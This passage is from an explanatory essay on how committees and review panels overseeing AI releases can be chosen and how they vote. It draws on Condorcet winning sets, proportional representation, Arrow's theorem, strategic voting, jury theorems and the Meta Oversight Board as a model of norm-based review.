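| 3 | 62% | 50% |
| 4 | 53% | 40% |
| 5 | 46.5% | 33% |
| 12 | 27% | 15% |
| 40 | 11% | 5% |
| 60 | 8% | 3% |

For very large committees, filling the seats in stages works better, because later members can be chosen to suit the voters whom earlier ones left dissatisfied. This gives a limit of about 4.91/k, or 0.5 per cent for 1,000 members, compared with 0.8 per cent from the formula above.

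### Whether three or four are enough

No known election requires more than three members, but nobody has proved that three, or even four, are always enough. *Condorcet Dimension and Pareto Optimality for Matchings and Beyond* (2026) lists the question as open. Charikar, Lassota and colleagues conjectured that 2/(k+1) is the true limit for every k. If they are right, four members are always enough, and so are three under the definition used here, which allows exactly half of the voters to prefer an outsider.

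In *MILP the Gap*, Zilberstein, Martins and Berker (2026) searched for counterexamples by computer. Earlier searches had to fix the number of voters in advance, but they described an electorate by the share of voters with each possible ranking, so their results hold for any number of voters. They found that three members are enough in every election with up to eight candidates. With eight candidates, it is always possible to choose three members so that no more than 44.4 per cent of voters prefer any given outsider to all three. They could not get useful limits for larger elections because the number of possible rankings grows so fast (there are 40,320 for eight candidates). Eight candidates is a realistic number for a shortlist, but a small one if anybody in the country can stand.

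The problem gets easier if voters' opinions have some structure. de Azevedo and Hennebelle (2026), in *Condorcet-Winning Sets and Peer Selection in Planar Metric Elections*, place voters and candidates on a plane and assume that people prefer whoever is closest. The two axes could be how much risk someone would accept from AI and how widely they think companies should share it. If closeness means straight-line distance, four members are enough. A single representative can also be chosen so that no more than two-thirds of voters prefer any one outsider, whereas without the plane almost all voters might. Three members are enough if people instead add up their disagreements on the two issues, or consider only the larger one, and the candidates are the voters themselves. When the candidates are a separate group, the best known result under these two measures is four. The paper that proved this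 result initially claimed three, but its authors later corrected the claim.

Real opinions about AI probably have more than two dimensions, so five is the safest number to rely on.

### A favourite member is not a majority

The theorem covers only the best possible committee of five, which may not be the five that a company or a minister appoints. Even with the best five, 46.5 per cent of the population could prefer the same outsider to every member, and the committee might then have trouble getting its decisions accepted.

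It also counts a voter as satisfied if they prefer just one member to the outsider, even if they strongly dislike the other four, who can outvote that member every time. In the release example, everyone has a spokesperson who agrees with them completely, so no one would prefer an outsider to all three spokespeople. Yet the committee chooses general release over the vetted release that most people prefer.

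Song and colleagues think that comparing an outsider only with each voter's favourite member is especially hard to justify for large committees. On a committee of 20, a rejected candidate could fairly ask why a voter's liking for one member should count against everyone left out. They therefore compare the outsider with each voter's t-th favourite member, where t can be two or more. When t is two, their results show that 19 members are always enough to keep a majority from preferring any single outsider, and that fewer than five sometimes are not. As t grows, the number of members required gets close to 2t. A large committee can therefore come close to meeting a much more demanding standard, under which no majority of voters prefers the same outsider to their own median members.

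Another way to strengthen the guarantee is to require that every outsider would lose a head-to-head vote against at least one member. *Winning in the Limit* (2026) calls such a committee Condorcet-dominating. Suppose a committee consists of X and Y, and Z is an outsider. If 30 per cent of voters prefer only X to Z, another 30 per cent prefer only Y to Z, and 40 per cent prefer Z to both, then X and Y are a Condorcet winning set because 60 per cent of voters prefer one of them to Z. They are not Condorcet-dominating, because Z would beat either of them by 70 to 30.

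No fixed number of seats is enough for this stronger condition. Crossing out beaten candidates does satisfy it, since everybody crossed out has lost to a particular member, but the committee grows with the number of candidates. A fixed size is possible if slightly less than a majority will do. According to Song and colleagues, one team proved that 5,227,032 members are enough to ensure that, for each outsider, 49 per cent of voters prefer one particular member, and another team reduced this to 3,927. Both numbers are too large to be much use to somebody setting up a committee.

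To choose any of these committees, the organiser must know how the population ranks the candidates. Getting these rankings is harder than the computing, because a computer can check all of the roughly 75 million ways to choose five people out of 100. The organiser could use a random sample of voters, but with 100 candidates, by Hoeffding's inequality, the organiser would need about 10,500 of them for 95 per cent confidence that a committee which meets the 46.5 per cent limit in the sample is a Condorcet winning set for the population. The sample has to be this large because it must be accurate for all 75 million committees at once. By comparison, a random panel of 270 could settle a question on which the public is split 55 to 45.

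Choosing a small committee well therefore requires consulting many people about the candidates instead of about policies. This may be worthwhile for a standing committee that will decide dozens of questions, but hardly for one that will decide a single question. The voters would also have to know 100 candidates' views on AI well enough to rank them.

### How large a group must be to claim a seat

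A Condorcet winning set protects majorities, so a group with 40 per cent of the voters may get nobody it likes, even if it is united. Proportional representation is meant to prevent this by giving large enough minorities a claim to seats.

Much of the theory uses approval ballots, on which voters tick every candidate they find acceptable. With n voters and k seats, each seat's equal share is n/k voters. If at least that many voters all approve of the same candidate, justified representation requires that at least one of them approves of somebody on the committee. The threshold is 20 per cent of the voters for five seats, 8.3 per cent for 12 and 2.5 per cent for 40. This guarantee is modest, because the rest of the group may approve of no one on the committee.

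No rule could protect much smaller groups either. If there are five seats and six equal groups each approve only of their own candidate, one group with 16.7 per cent of the voters gets no seat. In the release example, a group needs 25 per cent of the voters to be guaranteed a seat on a committee of four, the size of OpenAI's. The 20 per cent bloc that wants to hold the model back would not be guaranteed a seat on that committee, but would be on a committee of five.

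Minorities can do better under such a rule than in a lottery. A random panel needs 59 members for a 95 per cent chance of including somebody from a 5 per cent minority, whereas a committee of 20 can guarantee that minority a seat. To secure it, the minority's members must find a candidate, know about each other's support and all vote. If they split evenly between two candidates, each half falls below the threshold and they may get no seat.

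The core is a much stronger condition. A committee is in the core if no group of voters could fill its proportional share of the seats with candidates such that every member of the group approves of more of them than of the committee's members. Suppose that 60 out of 100 voters approve of one slate of candidates, 40 approve of another, and there are five seats. If the seats went to the candidates with the most approvals, the larger group would take all five. But a proportional share is one seat for every 20 voters, so the group of 40 is entitled to two, and a committee in the core must have three members from the larger group's slate and two from the smaller group's.

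In 1895 the Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele proposed a rule that gets this right. Each voter contributes 1 point for the first member they approve of, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and the committee with the most points wins. Giving all five seats to the larger slate earns 137 points, a four-to-one split earns 165, and a three-to-two split earns 170. With up to eight seats, at least one of the highest-scoring committees is always in the core, but with more seats, sometimes none of them is.

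*Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) proved that a committee in the core always exists, which had been the main open question in this field. It also gives an algorithm that computes one in polynomial time. In the proof, each voter has one unit of imaginary money, and a seat costs n/k units. Voters pay towards members they approve of, but each must keep at least as much as they pay to any one member. A committee is in the core if voters can pay so that no member receives more than the price of a seat, and the supporters of any losing candidate have less than that price left between them. In the example, the 60 voters can each pay a quarter of a unit to each of their three members and keep a quarter. The other 40 can each pay a third to each of their two members and keep a third. The larger group then has 15 units left and the smaller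 one about 13, so neither can afford another seat at 20 units.

These payments rule out a breakaway. If a group leaves with its own list of candidates, its members can keep paying for anyone on the list who was already on the committee, and offer each new candidate the amount they had kept back. Each member approves of more candidates on the list than on the committee, and kept back at least as much as any payment they made, so each offers at least one full unit in total. But each old committee member on the list receives no more than the price, and each new candidate receives less than the price. The offers therefore add up to less than the list costs, so the group must have fewer people than the list's cost in units.

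Ranked ballots do not allow such a strong result, because a voter who finds one member acceptable can still prefer somebody slightly better. On an approval ballot, that voter would have no complaint about a single missing candidate. In the worst five-seat elections in the table, an outsider can appeal to almost 33 per cent of the voters, where the core would allow less than 20 per cent.

Even a committee in the core can decide against the majority. Suppose that in the release example each bloc approves only of candidates who share its views, and there are five seats. If each seat requires 20 per cent of voters, the 55 per cent bloc can claim only two, because three would require 60 per cent. A committee with two members from the 25 per cent bloc, two from the 55 per cent bloc and one from the 20 per cent bloc is therefore in the core, but it votes three to two for general release over vetted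 release. Requiring fewer voters per seat fixes this. Becker and colleagues' proof also works for any requirement above n/(k+1), which for five seats is just under 17 per cent of voters. At 17 per cent, the largest bloc can claim three of the five seats and wins the vote.

### When rankings are too little information

A committee usually has to decide matters that nobody foresaw when voters elected it. Skowron (2016), in *What Do We Elect Committees For?*, proposed judging an elected committee by its decisions, and found that the best way to elect one depends on how it will vote afterwards. Jaworski and Skowron, in *Evaluating Committees for Representative Democracies*, studied the case where voters rank the candidates and the committee then decides a series of yes-or-no issues unknown at the time of the election. As Caragiannis and colleagues report, Jaworski and Skowron proved that no deterministic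 rule for choosing the committee from these rankings can put any limit on its distortion.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the whole population agrees on every issue, and six candidates each disagree with it on one. The voters' rankings reflect only how often each candidate disagrees with them, so the rankings can't distinguish between these six or show whose mistakes overlap. A rule might therefore pick three who are all wrong about the same issue, and their committee would get that issue wrong unanimously. If the other three are each wrong about a different issue, any two of them would outvote the third's mistake, and their committee would get every issue right. The distortion is then infinite, because the better committee would have caused no dissatisfaction.

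For the same kind of yes-or-no issues, a panel drawn at random from the voters has an expected distortion of 1+O(1/√k), according to Caragiannis and colleagues, so it approaches 1 as the panel grows. Its members are a sample of the people who will live with the decision, whereas the candidates in an election may not be. An organiser who prefers an election can ask candidates to publish their positions on specific issues, such as when a company should have to withdraw a model, though this would help only with issues that someone foresaw.

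### Asking voters for less

Ranking even 20 people is tedious, and several recent papers study how much voters can leave out. One option is to have voters sort the candidates into a few levels of approval. *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (2026) finds that for committees of a fixed size, the best possible worst-case distortion grows in proportion to m^(1/t), where m is the number of candidates and t is the number of thresholds between levels. For 100 candidates, this factor falls from 100 with one threshold to 10 with two and about 4.6 with three. A randomized rule does as well as a deterministic rule with one more threshold. These worst-case figures leave out a constant factor, but they suggest that a ballot with three or four levels is much better than a yes-or-no ballot.

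*Query-Based Committee Selection* (Zimet, Alouf-Heffetz and Talmon, 2026) instead limits the total effort asked of each voter, and counts harder questions as more effort. Picking a favourite out of ten candidates, for instance, takes less effort than dividing the ten into a better and a worse half. In simulated elections, the most efficient approach was to have voters split the candidates into groups and then split the groups again. Zimet and colleagues measured success by how closely the resulting committee matched the one that full rankings would have produced under a standard points system (k-Borda). They did not test whether the committee was a Condorcet winning set.

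Organisers can also ask each voter about only some of the candidates. Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots*, try to maximise the number of voters who approve of at least one member. Their algorithm fills one seat at a time. It asks random samples of voters about batches of candidates, estimates how many additional voters each candidate would satisfy, seats the best one and draws new samples for the next seat. With full information, this greedy method satisfies at least 63 per cent as many voters as the best possible committee, and no fast algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP. With samples, it can get as close to 63 per cent as the organiser wants, provided the samples are large enough.

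The number of questions doesn't depend on the size of the population. The formula requires about 370,000 yes-or-no answers to fill five seats from 100 candidates, using batches of 20, with 95 per cent confidence that the committee will satisfy at least 57 per cent as many voters as the best one would. That is less than 1 per cent of the 100 million answers in a full vote of a million people, but more than the 300,000 in a full vote of a town of 3,000. In tests on real data, the algorithms needed far fewer questions than the theory requires.

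Finding a diverse committee takes far fewer questions than finding a proportional one. Lindeboom and colleagues cite an earlier algorithm that finds a committee satisfying a stronger form of justified representation, but the number of questions it needs grows with k⁶, a factor that increases 64-fold when the number of seats doubles. Voters' mistakes also increase the number of questions. If voters make even occasional mistakes, the number needed for the 63 per cent guarantee grows in proportion to n × m, as it would if the organiser asked every voter about every candidate.

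The data in these tests came from Polis, an online platform where people write short statements and vote on each other's. The "candidates" were therefore opinions, and the "committee" was a short list of statements that reflected the views of as many participants as possible. An organiser could use the same method to give a small panel a summary of public opinion, without asking anyone to choose the panel's members.

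## How members' votes are combined, and where small committees go wrong

Regardless of how organisers choose a panel, its members must combine their opinions into one decision. In the release example, the three blocs' spokespeople cannot do this by majority vote because their votes form a cycle.

| Vote | For the first option | For the second option | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 25% and 20% blocs | 55% bloc | A, by 2 to 1 |
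| B or C | 25% and 55% blocs | 20% bloc | B, by 2 to 1 |
| C or A | 55% and 20% blocs | 25% bloc | C, by 2 to 1 |

Whichever option the panel picks, two of its three members would prefer the same alternative, even though the population has a clear winner, release to vetted users (B).

The members may not notice the cycle, because committees often vote on two options and then put the winner up against the third. If the chair starts with A against B, A wins and then loses to C. Starting with B against C makes A the final winner, and starting with C against A makes B the final winner. The chair can therefore get any of the three options chosen, without persuading anybody, by saving it for last.

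A lottery can produce the same panel. The chance that three random members come from three different blocs is 6 × 0.25 × 0.55 × 0.20, or 16.5 per cent. In this example, a panel with an odd number of members has a cycle whenever no bloc holds a majority of the seats, so the chance of a cycle is easy to calculate for larger panels too.

| Members | 3 | 5 | 21 | 101 | 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
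| Chance of a cycle | 16.5% | 25% | 31% | 16% | under 0.1% |

Cycles become more common at first as the panel grows, because one bloc often has a majority on a very small panel by luck, which prevents a cycle. That bloc may be the wrong one. In 26 per cent of cases, a panel of three has a clear winner other than B. Only a large panel reliably gives the 55 per cent bloc the majority it has in the population.

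### Arrow's theorem

Other voting methods avoid cycles, but they have problems of their own. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked which methods of turning individual rankings into a collective ranking meet a few modest conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five:

- Unrestricted domain: the method works whatever rankings the members have.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
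- Weak Pareto: if everybody prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no member whose strict preferences always become the collective ones.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how members rank those two.

Arrow proved that no method meets all five conditions if there are more than two options. The proof works for any finite number of members from two upwards, so making a panel smaller or larger can change how often the problem occurs but cannot rule it out.

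Voting on pairs of options violates social ordering, as the three spokespeople found. The Borda count, which gives an option points for its place on each ballot, always produces a ranking but violates independence. Suppose one voter ranks the options A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. If a first place earns four points and a last place earns one, B beats A by 11 to 10. If the first voter then moves B to the bottom, B's total drops to 9 and A wins, even though no voter has changed their order of A and B.

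Different methods can also give different winners. Conitzer and colleagues apply three of them to the 23 ballots that produced a cycle in their example. The Borda count picks C, with 25 points to 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff, which removes the option with the fewest first places and passes its ballots to their next choice, picks A. Ranked pairs, which drops the narrowest majority in the cycle, picks B. None of the three is obviously wrong, so a panel should choose its method before anyone knows how members will vote.

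Allan Gibbard showed that if a panel drops the condition that "equally good" carries over from one pair of options to the next, it only ends up with a group whose members can each veto a change that the rest of the group wants. Small committees that decide by consensus work much like this. They avoid cycles, but they often fail to prefer any option to another, which tends to favour whatever the company was already doing.

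Most social choice theorists give up the independence condition. The political scientist Gerry Mackie points out that calling the other alternatives "irrelevant" is misleading. In the American presidential election of 2000, the condition would forbid using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to compare Al Gore with George W. Bush, even though Nader was on the ballot. A panel could likewise learn something from where its members place option C. Someone who ranks A first and B last, with C in between, may prefer A to B more strongly than someone who ranks them first and second. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that panels must weaken independence to avoid dictators and vetoes, and that doing so makes many workable methods available.

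### Strategic voting

In the 1970s Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a related theorem about rules that pick one winner, without using chance, from three or more options that could each win. Under any such rule, unless one member is a dictator, a member can sometimes get a better result by voting insincerely.

For example, on the panel of 20, the three blocs give A six first places, B nine and C five. Under instant runoff, C has the fewest and drops out, its five ballots pass to A, and A beats B by 11 to 9. The nine members who want B like A least, and they can get B chosen if two of them falsely put C first. A then has six first places and the other options have seven each, so A drops out, its six ballots pass to B, and B wins by 13 to 7.

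This theorem doesn't depend on the number of members either, but strategic voting is probably easier on a small panel. Conitzer and colleagues note that people have less reason to vote insincerely when they don't know what others want. Four people who have argued about a model for a week know each other's views well. On a panel of 1,000, one insincere vote seldom matters, though an organised group can still gain from voting the same way.

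### When majority voting works

In 1948 Duncan Black proved that majority voting cannot produce a cycle, even on a small panel, if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked when the options lie along a line, such as from hot to cold or from left to right, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. The winner is then the favourite of the median voter, who has as many voters on one side as on the other.

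The release options seem to lie along a line from general release (A) through vetted release (B) to no release (C). The 25 and 55 per cent blocs have single-peaked preferences, but the 20 per cent bloc does not, because it ranks the middle option, B, last. If its members ranked the options C, B, A instead, three spokespeople would choose B by two votes to one against either alternative. Rearranging the options along the line would not help, because the three rankings in such a cycle are not single-peaked in any order, as Morreau (2025) observes in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*.

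A panel may be able to resolve a cycle through discussion. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites research by Christian List and colleagues showing that deliberation sometimes brings people's preferences closer to single-peaked. For this to help, members need to agree on what the question is mainly about, but not on the answer. However, the 20 per cent bloc objects to privileged access, and discussing risk might not change that.

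Black's result can fail when the number of voters is even, as on OpenAI's committee of four. One remedy is to add a fixed ballot, or "phantom" voter, before anyone votes. It has to be single-peaked in the same order as the other ballots. A committee that wanted to lean towards caution could give the phantom the ranking C, B, A.

Ratings are another way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result, because they contain more information than rankings. Members might grade each option as excellent, good, acceptable, poor or terrible, and the panel could then rank the options by their median grades. With an odd number of members, this meets versions of all five of Arrow's conditions. But members must mean roughly the same thing by each grade. If their standards differ greatly, the grades provide no more usable information than rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies. Numerical scores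 have the same weakness. Amartya Sen showed that measuring how strongly each person feels isn't enough to avoid the impossibility unless one can also compare the strength of different people's feelings.

Taking the median also makes it harder to gain by exaggerating. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one person thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6. If the first person rates it honestly, the average is 5. If they give it 0 instead, the average falls to 4, but the median stays at 6. No one can bring the median closer to the rating they want by misreporting it. This protection applies to decisions about a single number, but a member who wants A to finish ahead of B may still gain by giving A the top grade and B the lowest.

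The simplest way to avoid these problems is to offer only two options. Majority voting then gives a result unless there is a tie, and nobody gains by voting insincerely. But whoever picks the two options has a great deal of power. In the cycle of the three spokespeople, for example, A beats B but loses to C.

Adding options can be just as unfair. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a group in which 52 per cent prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. Somebody lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, its supporters split evenly, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48 per cent. If a company split vetted release into three similar schemes, and the 55 per cent bloc divided evenly among them, general release would come first with 25 per cent. Voting methods that are "independent of clones" prevent this, but the Borda count is not one of them.

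### Do the theorems rule out collective control of AI?

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Arrow's theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers like the ones those people prefer. Mishra concludes that no unique voting rule can democratically align AI systems with everyone's values, and therefore recommends that developers publish the rule they use to combine people's feedback and build models for particular groups of users rather than one model for all.

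Publishing the rule is sensible, since two developers with the same feedback could train different models if they combined it differently. But Arrow proved that every rule sometimes violates one of his conditions, which is much weaker than proving that no rule is good enough to use. In Mishra's example, 30 per cent of people rank three answers 1, 2, 3, 45 per cent rank them 2, 3, 1 and 25 per cent rank them 3, 1, 2. Mishra names answer 1 as the winner under plurality voting and answer 2 under majority rule. These labels appear to be wrong, because answer 2 has the most first places, and majorities prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, so no answer beats both of the others. The example still shows that rules can disagree, because instant runoff would pick answer 1.

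Mishra also uses Sen's theorem that no rule can always respect both two people's personal rights and unanimous preferences. In Sen's example, a prude and a libertine decide which of them, if either, should read a scandalous novel. The prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than expose the libertine to it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have it go unread. If each may decide about his own reading, the libertine will read the book and the prude won't, even though both would prefer that the prude read it instead.

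Mishra infers from this that any model trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. This doesn't follow, because Sen only showed that a conflict can arise for some combinations of preferences. Mishra's AI example contains no such conflict. Its two raters both prefer the third of three statements to the first, and letting one of them choose between the second and third leads to the second without contradiction. When a preference is private, a developer can often let users set it for themselves instead of putting it to a vote.

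In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how often conditions like Arrow's are violated, rather than treating them as pass-or-fail tests. One such condition is that nobody should get a worse result by stating their preferences than by staying silent. An auditor could run an AI system with and without each person's input and count the violations. Some well-known voting rules break basic conditions, but only rarely. Bachmann and colleagues have not yet run such tests on an AI system, so it is unknown how often violations would occur. The same approach works for panels, where a cycle in 31 per cent of draws is a serious defect but a cycle in less than 0.1 per cent is hardly worth worrying about.

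They also suggest how stakeholders could decide in advance when a company may deploy a system. The stakeholders would choose a few safety measures using methods for electing committees, then set the threshold for each by taking a median. Nobody has yet worked out a provably fair way to choose the measures and thresholds together. Once the system is finished, it may still be unclear whether it has met a threshold, so a panel may have to vote on that as well.

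### When reviewers agree on the reasons but not the conclusion

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose a model is safe to release if and only if its tests would have revealed any dangerous abilities and its safeguards would stop people from misusing it. Three reviewers vote on both premises and on the conclusion.

| Reviewer | The tests are adequate | The safeguards work | The model is safe to release |
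|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but together they accept both premises and reject the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In the 1980s, legal scholars noticed it in courts with several judges, and List and the philosopher Philip Pettit later proved that the problem extends well beyond majority voting. The company may therefore release the model if the panel votes on the premises, but withhold it if the panel votes on the conclusion.

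Voting on the premises gives the public reasons that support the decision, which makes the decision easier to check. But it also invites strategic voting. The second reviewer, who thinks the model is unsafe, could block it by claiming the tests are inadequate too.

The two procedures also lead to different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer judges each premise correctly 80 per cent of the time, and errors are independent. If the model is safe, a panel voting on the premises approves it 80 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for a panel voting on the conclusion. If exactly one premise is false, the panel wrongly approves the model 9 per cent of the time when it votes on the premises and 7 per cent when it votes on the conclusion. A panel that fears a bad release much more than a needless delay therefore has some reason to vote on the conclusion.

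Adding reviewers does not necessarily solve the problem. With 101 reviewers who are right about each premise 65 per cent of the time, a vote on the premises almost always approves a safe model. But only 42 per cent of reviewers, on average, believe both premises, so a vote on the conclusion approves the same model 6 per cent of the time.

### Why larger panels should be right more often

The premises in a safety case are matters of fact, so a panel can be right or wrong about them in a way that it cannot when it chooses between values. The Marquis de Condorcet, who also discovered voting cycles, published a theorem about such questions in 1785. If there are two possible answers, and each member independently has the same better-than-even chance of being right, a majority is more likely to be right the more members there are. (The number has to be odd, to avoid ties.)

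If members are right 60 per cent of the time, a majority is right about 68 per cent of the time with five members, 75 per cent with 11 and 98 per cent with 101. A committee of four that settles ties by tossing a coin is right 65 per cent of the time, exactly as often as a committee of three. The theorem also implies that if members are usually wrong, adding more makes the majority even less reliable.

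Taken literally, this means that a big enough crowd of slightly competent people is almost never wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls this conclusion untenable and attributes it to the assumption that members vote independently. A secret ballot stops members from copying each other, but they can still make the same mistake because they read the same report, learned the same methods or sat in the same hot room.

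*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) gives the example of an innocent person's hair that the wind has blown to a crime scene. A thousand jurors may interpret the hair sensibly and still convict that person. Someone who knew the truth and heard that the first ten jurors had got it wrong would expect the eleventh to get it wrong too, so the votes are not independent.

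In their model, a larger jury is more likely to interpret the evidence correctly, but adding members doesn't improve the evidence. The chance of a correct verdict therefore can't exceed the chance that the evidence points to the correct one. The table assumes that each member interprets the evidence correctly 60 per cent of the time. In the last column, all members see the same evidence, which is misleading in one case out of ten.

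| Members | Independent members | Same evidence, misleading in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68% | 65% |
| 11 | 75% | 70% |
| 101 | 98% | 88% |
| 1,001 | practically 100% | 90% |

The last column is more realistic for a panel that reviews a single safety case written by the company, although the 10 per cent figure is only an illustration. Dietrich and List also prove that even a unanimous verdict may not remove reasonable doubt. If a model was equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the review, a unanimous panel of any size could be at most 90 per cent sure that it is safe. An organisation that demands 99 per cent certainty would need better evidence, such as separate tests by an outside laboratory.

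Condorcet's theorem assumes that members' errors are independent and that each member is more likely to be right than wrong, but these assumptions are rarely true together. Errors are independent if we consider only cases in which members have the same evidence and the same background. But in some of those cases the evidence is misleading, and most members are likely to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still defends the more modest conclusion that larger groups tend to be more reliable but never become infallible.

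### How many independent opinions a panel has

The correction for members who influence each other's votes, k/(1+(k-1)r), also gives a rough idea of how much shared errors matter if r is the correlation between two members' errors. With a correlation of 0.2, twelve members count as 12/3.2, or 3.75, independent ones, and even a much larger panel would count as no more than five. If each of the twelve is right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right about two-thirds of the time, compared with three-quarters if their errors were independent.

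Five people whose errors are unrelated are therefore worth more than any number of people whose errors are correlated at 0.2, if all are equally competent. This is the best argument for diversity on a panel that has to settle facts, and it differs from the argument for a panel that resembles the public. All twelve members of a panel that matches the census perfectly could still make the same mistake if they all learned about the model from one presentation. Two engineers of the same age and nationality may have quite different blind spots if one builds models and the other works on breaking into them.

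Competence still matters, because a majority of five independent members who are each right 55 per cent of the time will be right only 59 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a single person who is right 60 per cent of the time. Organisers should look for people who know the subject but learned it in different ways. They can also give members evidence from several sources and ask them to write down their judgments before the discussion. These steps cost less than doubling the panel and may well achieve more.

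### How few votes it takes to control a panel

An outside party needs three votes to control a five-member panel, whether it gets them by bribery, friendship or the prospect of a job. On a panel of 101 it needs 51, and winning over that many people in secret is much harder.

The outside party also gains more from controlling one or two members when the panel is small. Suppose each of the other members is equally likely to vote either way. On a panel of five, the party wins 69 per cent of decisions if it controls one member and 88 per cent if it controls two. On a panel of 101, controlling one member raises its chance of winning from 50 to only 54 per cent, and controlling two raises it to 58 per cent.

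Often some members already agree with the outside party. Consider a panel of five with one member from the 25 per cent bloc, three from the 55 per cent bloc and one from the 20 per cent bloc. Two of the five already prefer general release (A) to vetted release (B). If the company persuades one of the other three to adopt the 25 per cent bloc's ranking, A beats B by three votes to two. C still beats A by three to two, so the panel now has a cycle. A friendly chair can still get A chosen by putting B against C first, because B eliminates C and then loses to A.

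The panel could require four votes out of five for a release. The company would then need to control four members instead of three, but a rival that wanted to block the release would need only two. Which rule is better depends on whether a wrongful release or a wrongful delay would do more harm.

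## Reviewers who apply an agreed norm instead of speaking for a group

In the release example, the three spokespeople disagree because each asks what their own bloc wants. Suppose instead that a regulator had published a standard before the company trained its model. Under this standard, outside testers make 1,000 attempts to get past the model's safeguards. If fewer than 10 succeed, the company may release the model to everyone (A). If 10 to 100 succeed, it may release the model to vetted users only (B), and if more than 100 succeed, it must hold the model back (C). If the testers succeed 40 times, any three people who apply the standard will choose B, even if one comes from the bloc that likes B least.

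A norm-committed reviewer is a panel member whose task is to apply a norm that somebody fixed in advance, regardless of what the member or any group would prefer. Judges are the most familiar example, since they are supposed to enforce a tax even if they think it is too high. If reviewers work like this, three of them may do as well as 300. But somebody other than the reviewers had to make the value judgment that 10 successful attacks in 1,000 are too many for a general release.

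### From a published standard to a precedent

Meta's Oversight Board reviews decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. Its 2021 case on Donald Trump's accounts shows how norm-based review works, step by step:

1. Somebody publishes a standard. The Board applies Meta's content rules and stated values, and checks them against international human rights law.
2. A case arrives. Facebook suspended Trump indefinitely the day after his supporters attacked the US Capitol, and asked the Board to review this.
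3. Reviewers work out what the standard requires and write down their reasons. The Board uses a test from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty. A restriction on speech must rest on a clear rule, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate.
4. They decide. The Board found that Facebook had been right to suspend Trump, because he had praised people engaged in violence, but wrong to do so indefinitely, because its published rules contained no such penalty.
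5. The company responds. The Board gave Facebook six months to choose a penalty that fitted its rules, and Facebook settled on two years.
6. The decision becomes a precedent. The Board's charter makes earlier decisions highly persuasive in similar cases, so later reviewers do not start from scratch.

Five members of Meta's Oversight Board normally decide a case, including at least one from the region it concerns. The draft decision then goes to the full Board, where a majority can send the case to a new panel. The Board had 20 members in July 2026 (Oversight Board, 2026). Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts and accounts, and must respond to its policy recommendations but doesn't have to adopt them.

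Two of the Board's members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), report in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that it has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and that Meta has adopted about 75 per cent of the recommendations in whole or in part. The adoption figure is the Board's own count, and a partly adopted recommendation may have changed very little. Other assessments are harsher. An abstract reposted in The Living Library's *The Meta Oversight Board’s First Term* calls the period a "tremendous missed opportunity".

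### Why such a panel could be small

A random panel has to be large because each member is a sample of the public. A norm-committed reviewer is more like a thermometer. A town needs one or two good ones, and it makes little difference which. The argument for a small panel of such reviewers has four premises:

1. The norm already has public authority, so the reviewers need no mandate of their own except to apply it.
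2. The norm is clear enough for competent reviewers to reach the same conclusion.
3. The reviewers are committed to the norm and independent of whoever has to obey it.
4. Outsiders can see the reviewers' mistakes and appeal against them.

If all four are true, it matters little who sits on the panel. This suggests a replacement test, which checks whether other qualified reviewers would reach the same decision given the same norm and evidence.

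Suppose 90 per cent of all qualified reviewers would rule the same way on a case, and organisers draw two panels of five from them at random. Each panel has a 99.1 per cent chance, P, of ruling with the 90 per cent. The probability that the two panels agree is P² + (1-P)², or about 98 per cent. The table gives this probability for other cases.

| Share of reviewers who would rule the same way | Panels of 1 | Panels of 5 | Panels of 21 |
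|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.5% | 99.8% | practically 100% |
| 90% | 82% | 98% | practically 100% |
| 80% | 68% | 89% | 99.8% |
| 60% | 52% | 57% | 71% |

Five reviewers are plenty if the norm leads nine out of ten reviewers to the same verdict. If it does so for only six out of ten, two panels of five agree only slightly more often than two coin flips would, and reaching 96 per cent agreement takes panels of about 100. A small panel therefore depends heavily on the second premise. The calculation also assumes that reviewers vote independently. Two panels can agree and both be wrong, particularly if their members share blind spots.

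### Where the norm gets its authority

Human rights law has a better claim to public authority than anything a company writes, because more than 170 countries have joined the covenant that the Board applies. Yoshino and Lemos recommend human rights law to AI companies as a set of values entirely external to the company. They would also accept rules that a company writes for itself, provided it commits to them in advance and cannot change them at its convenience.

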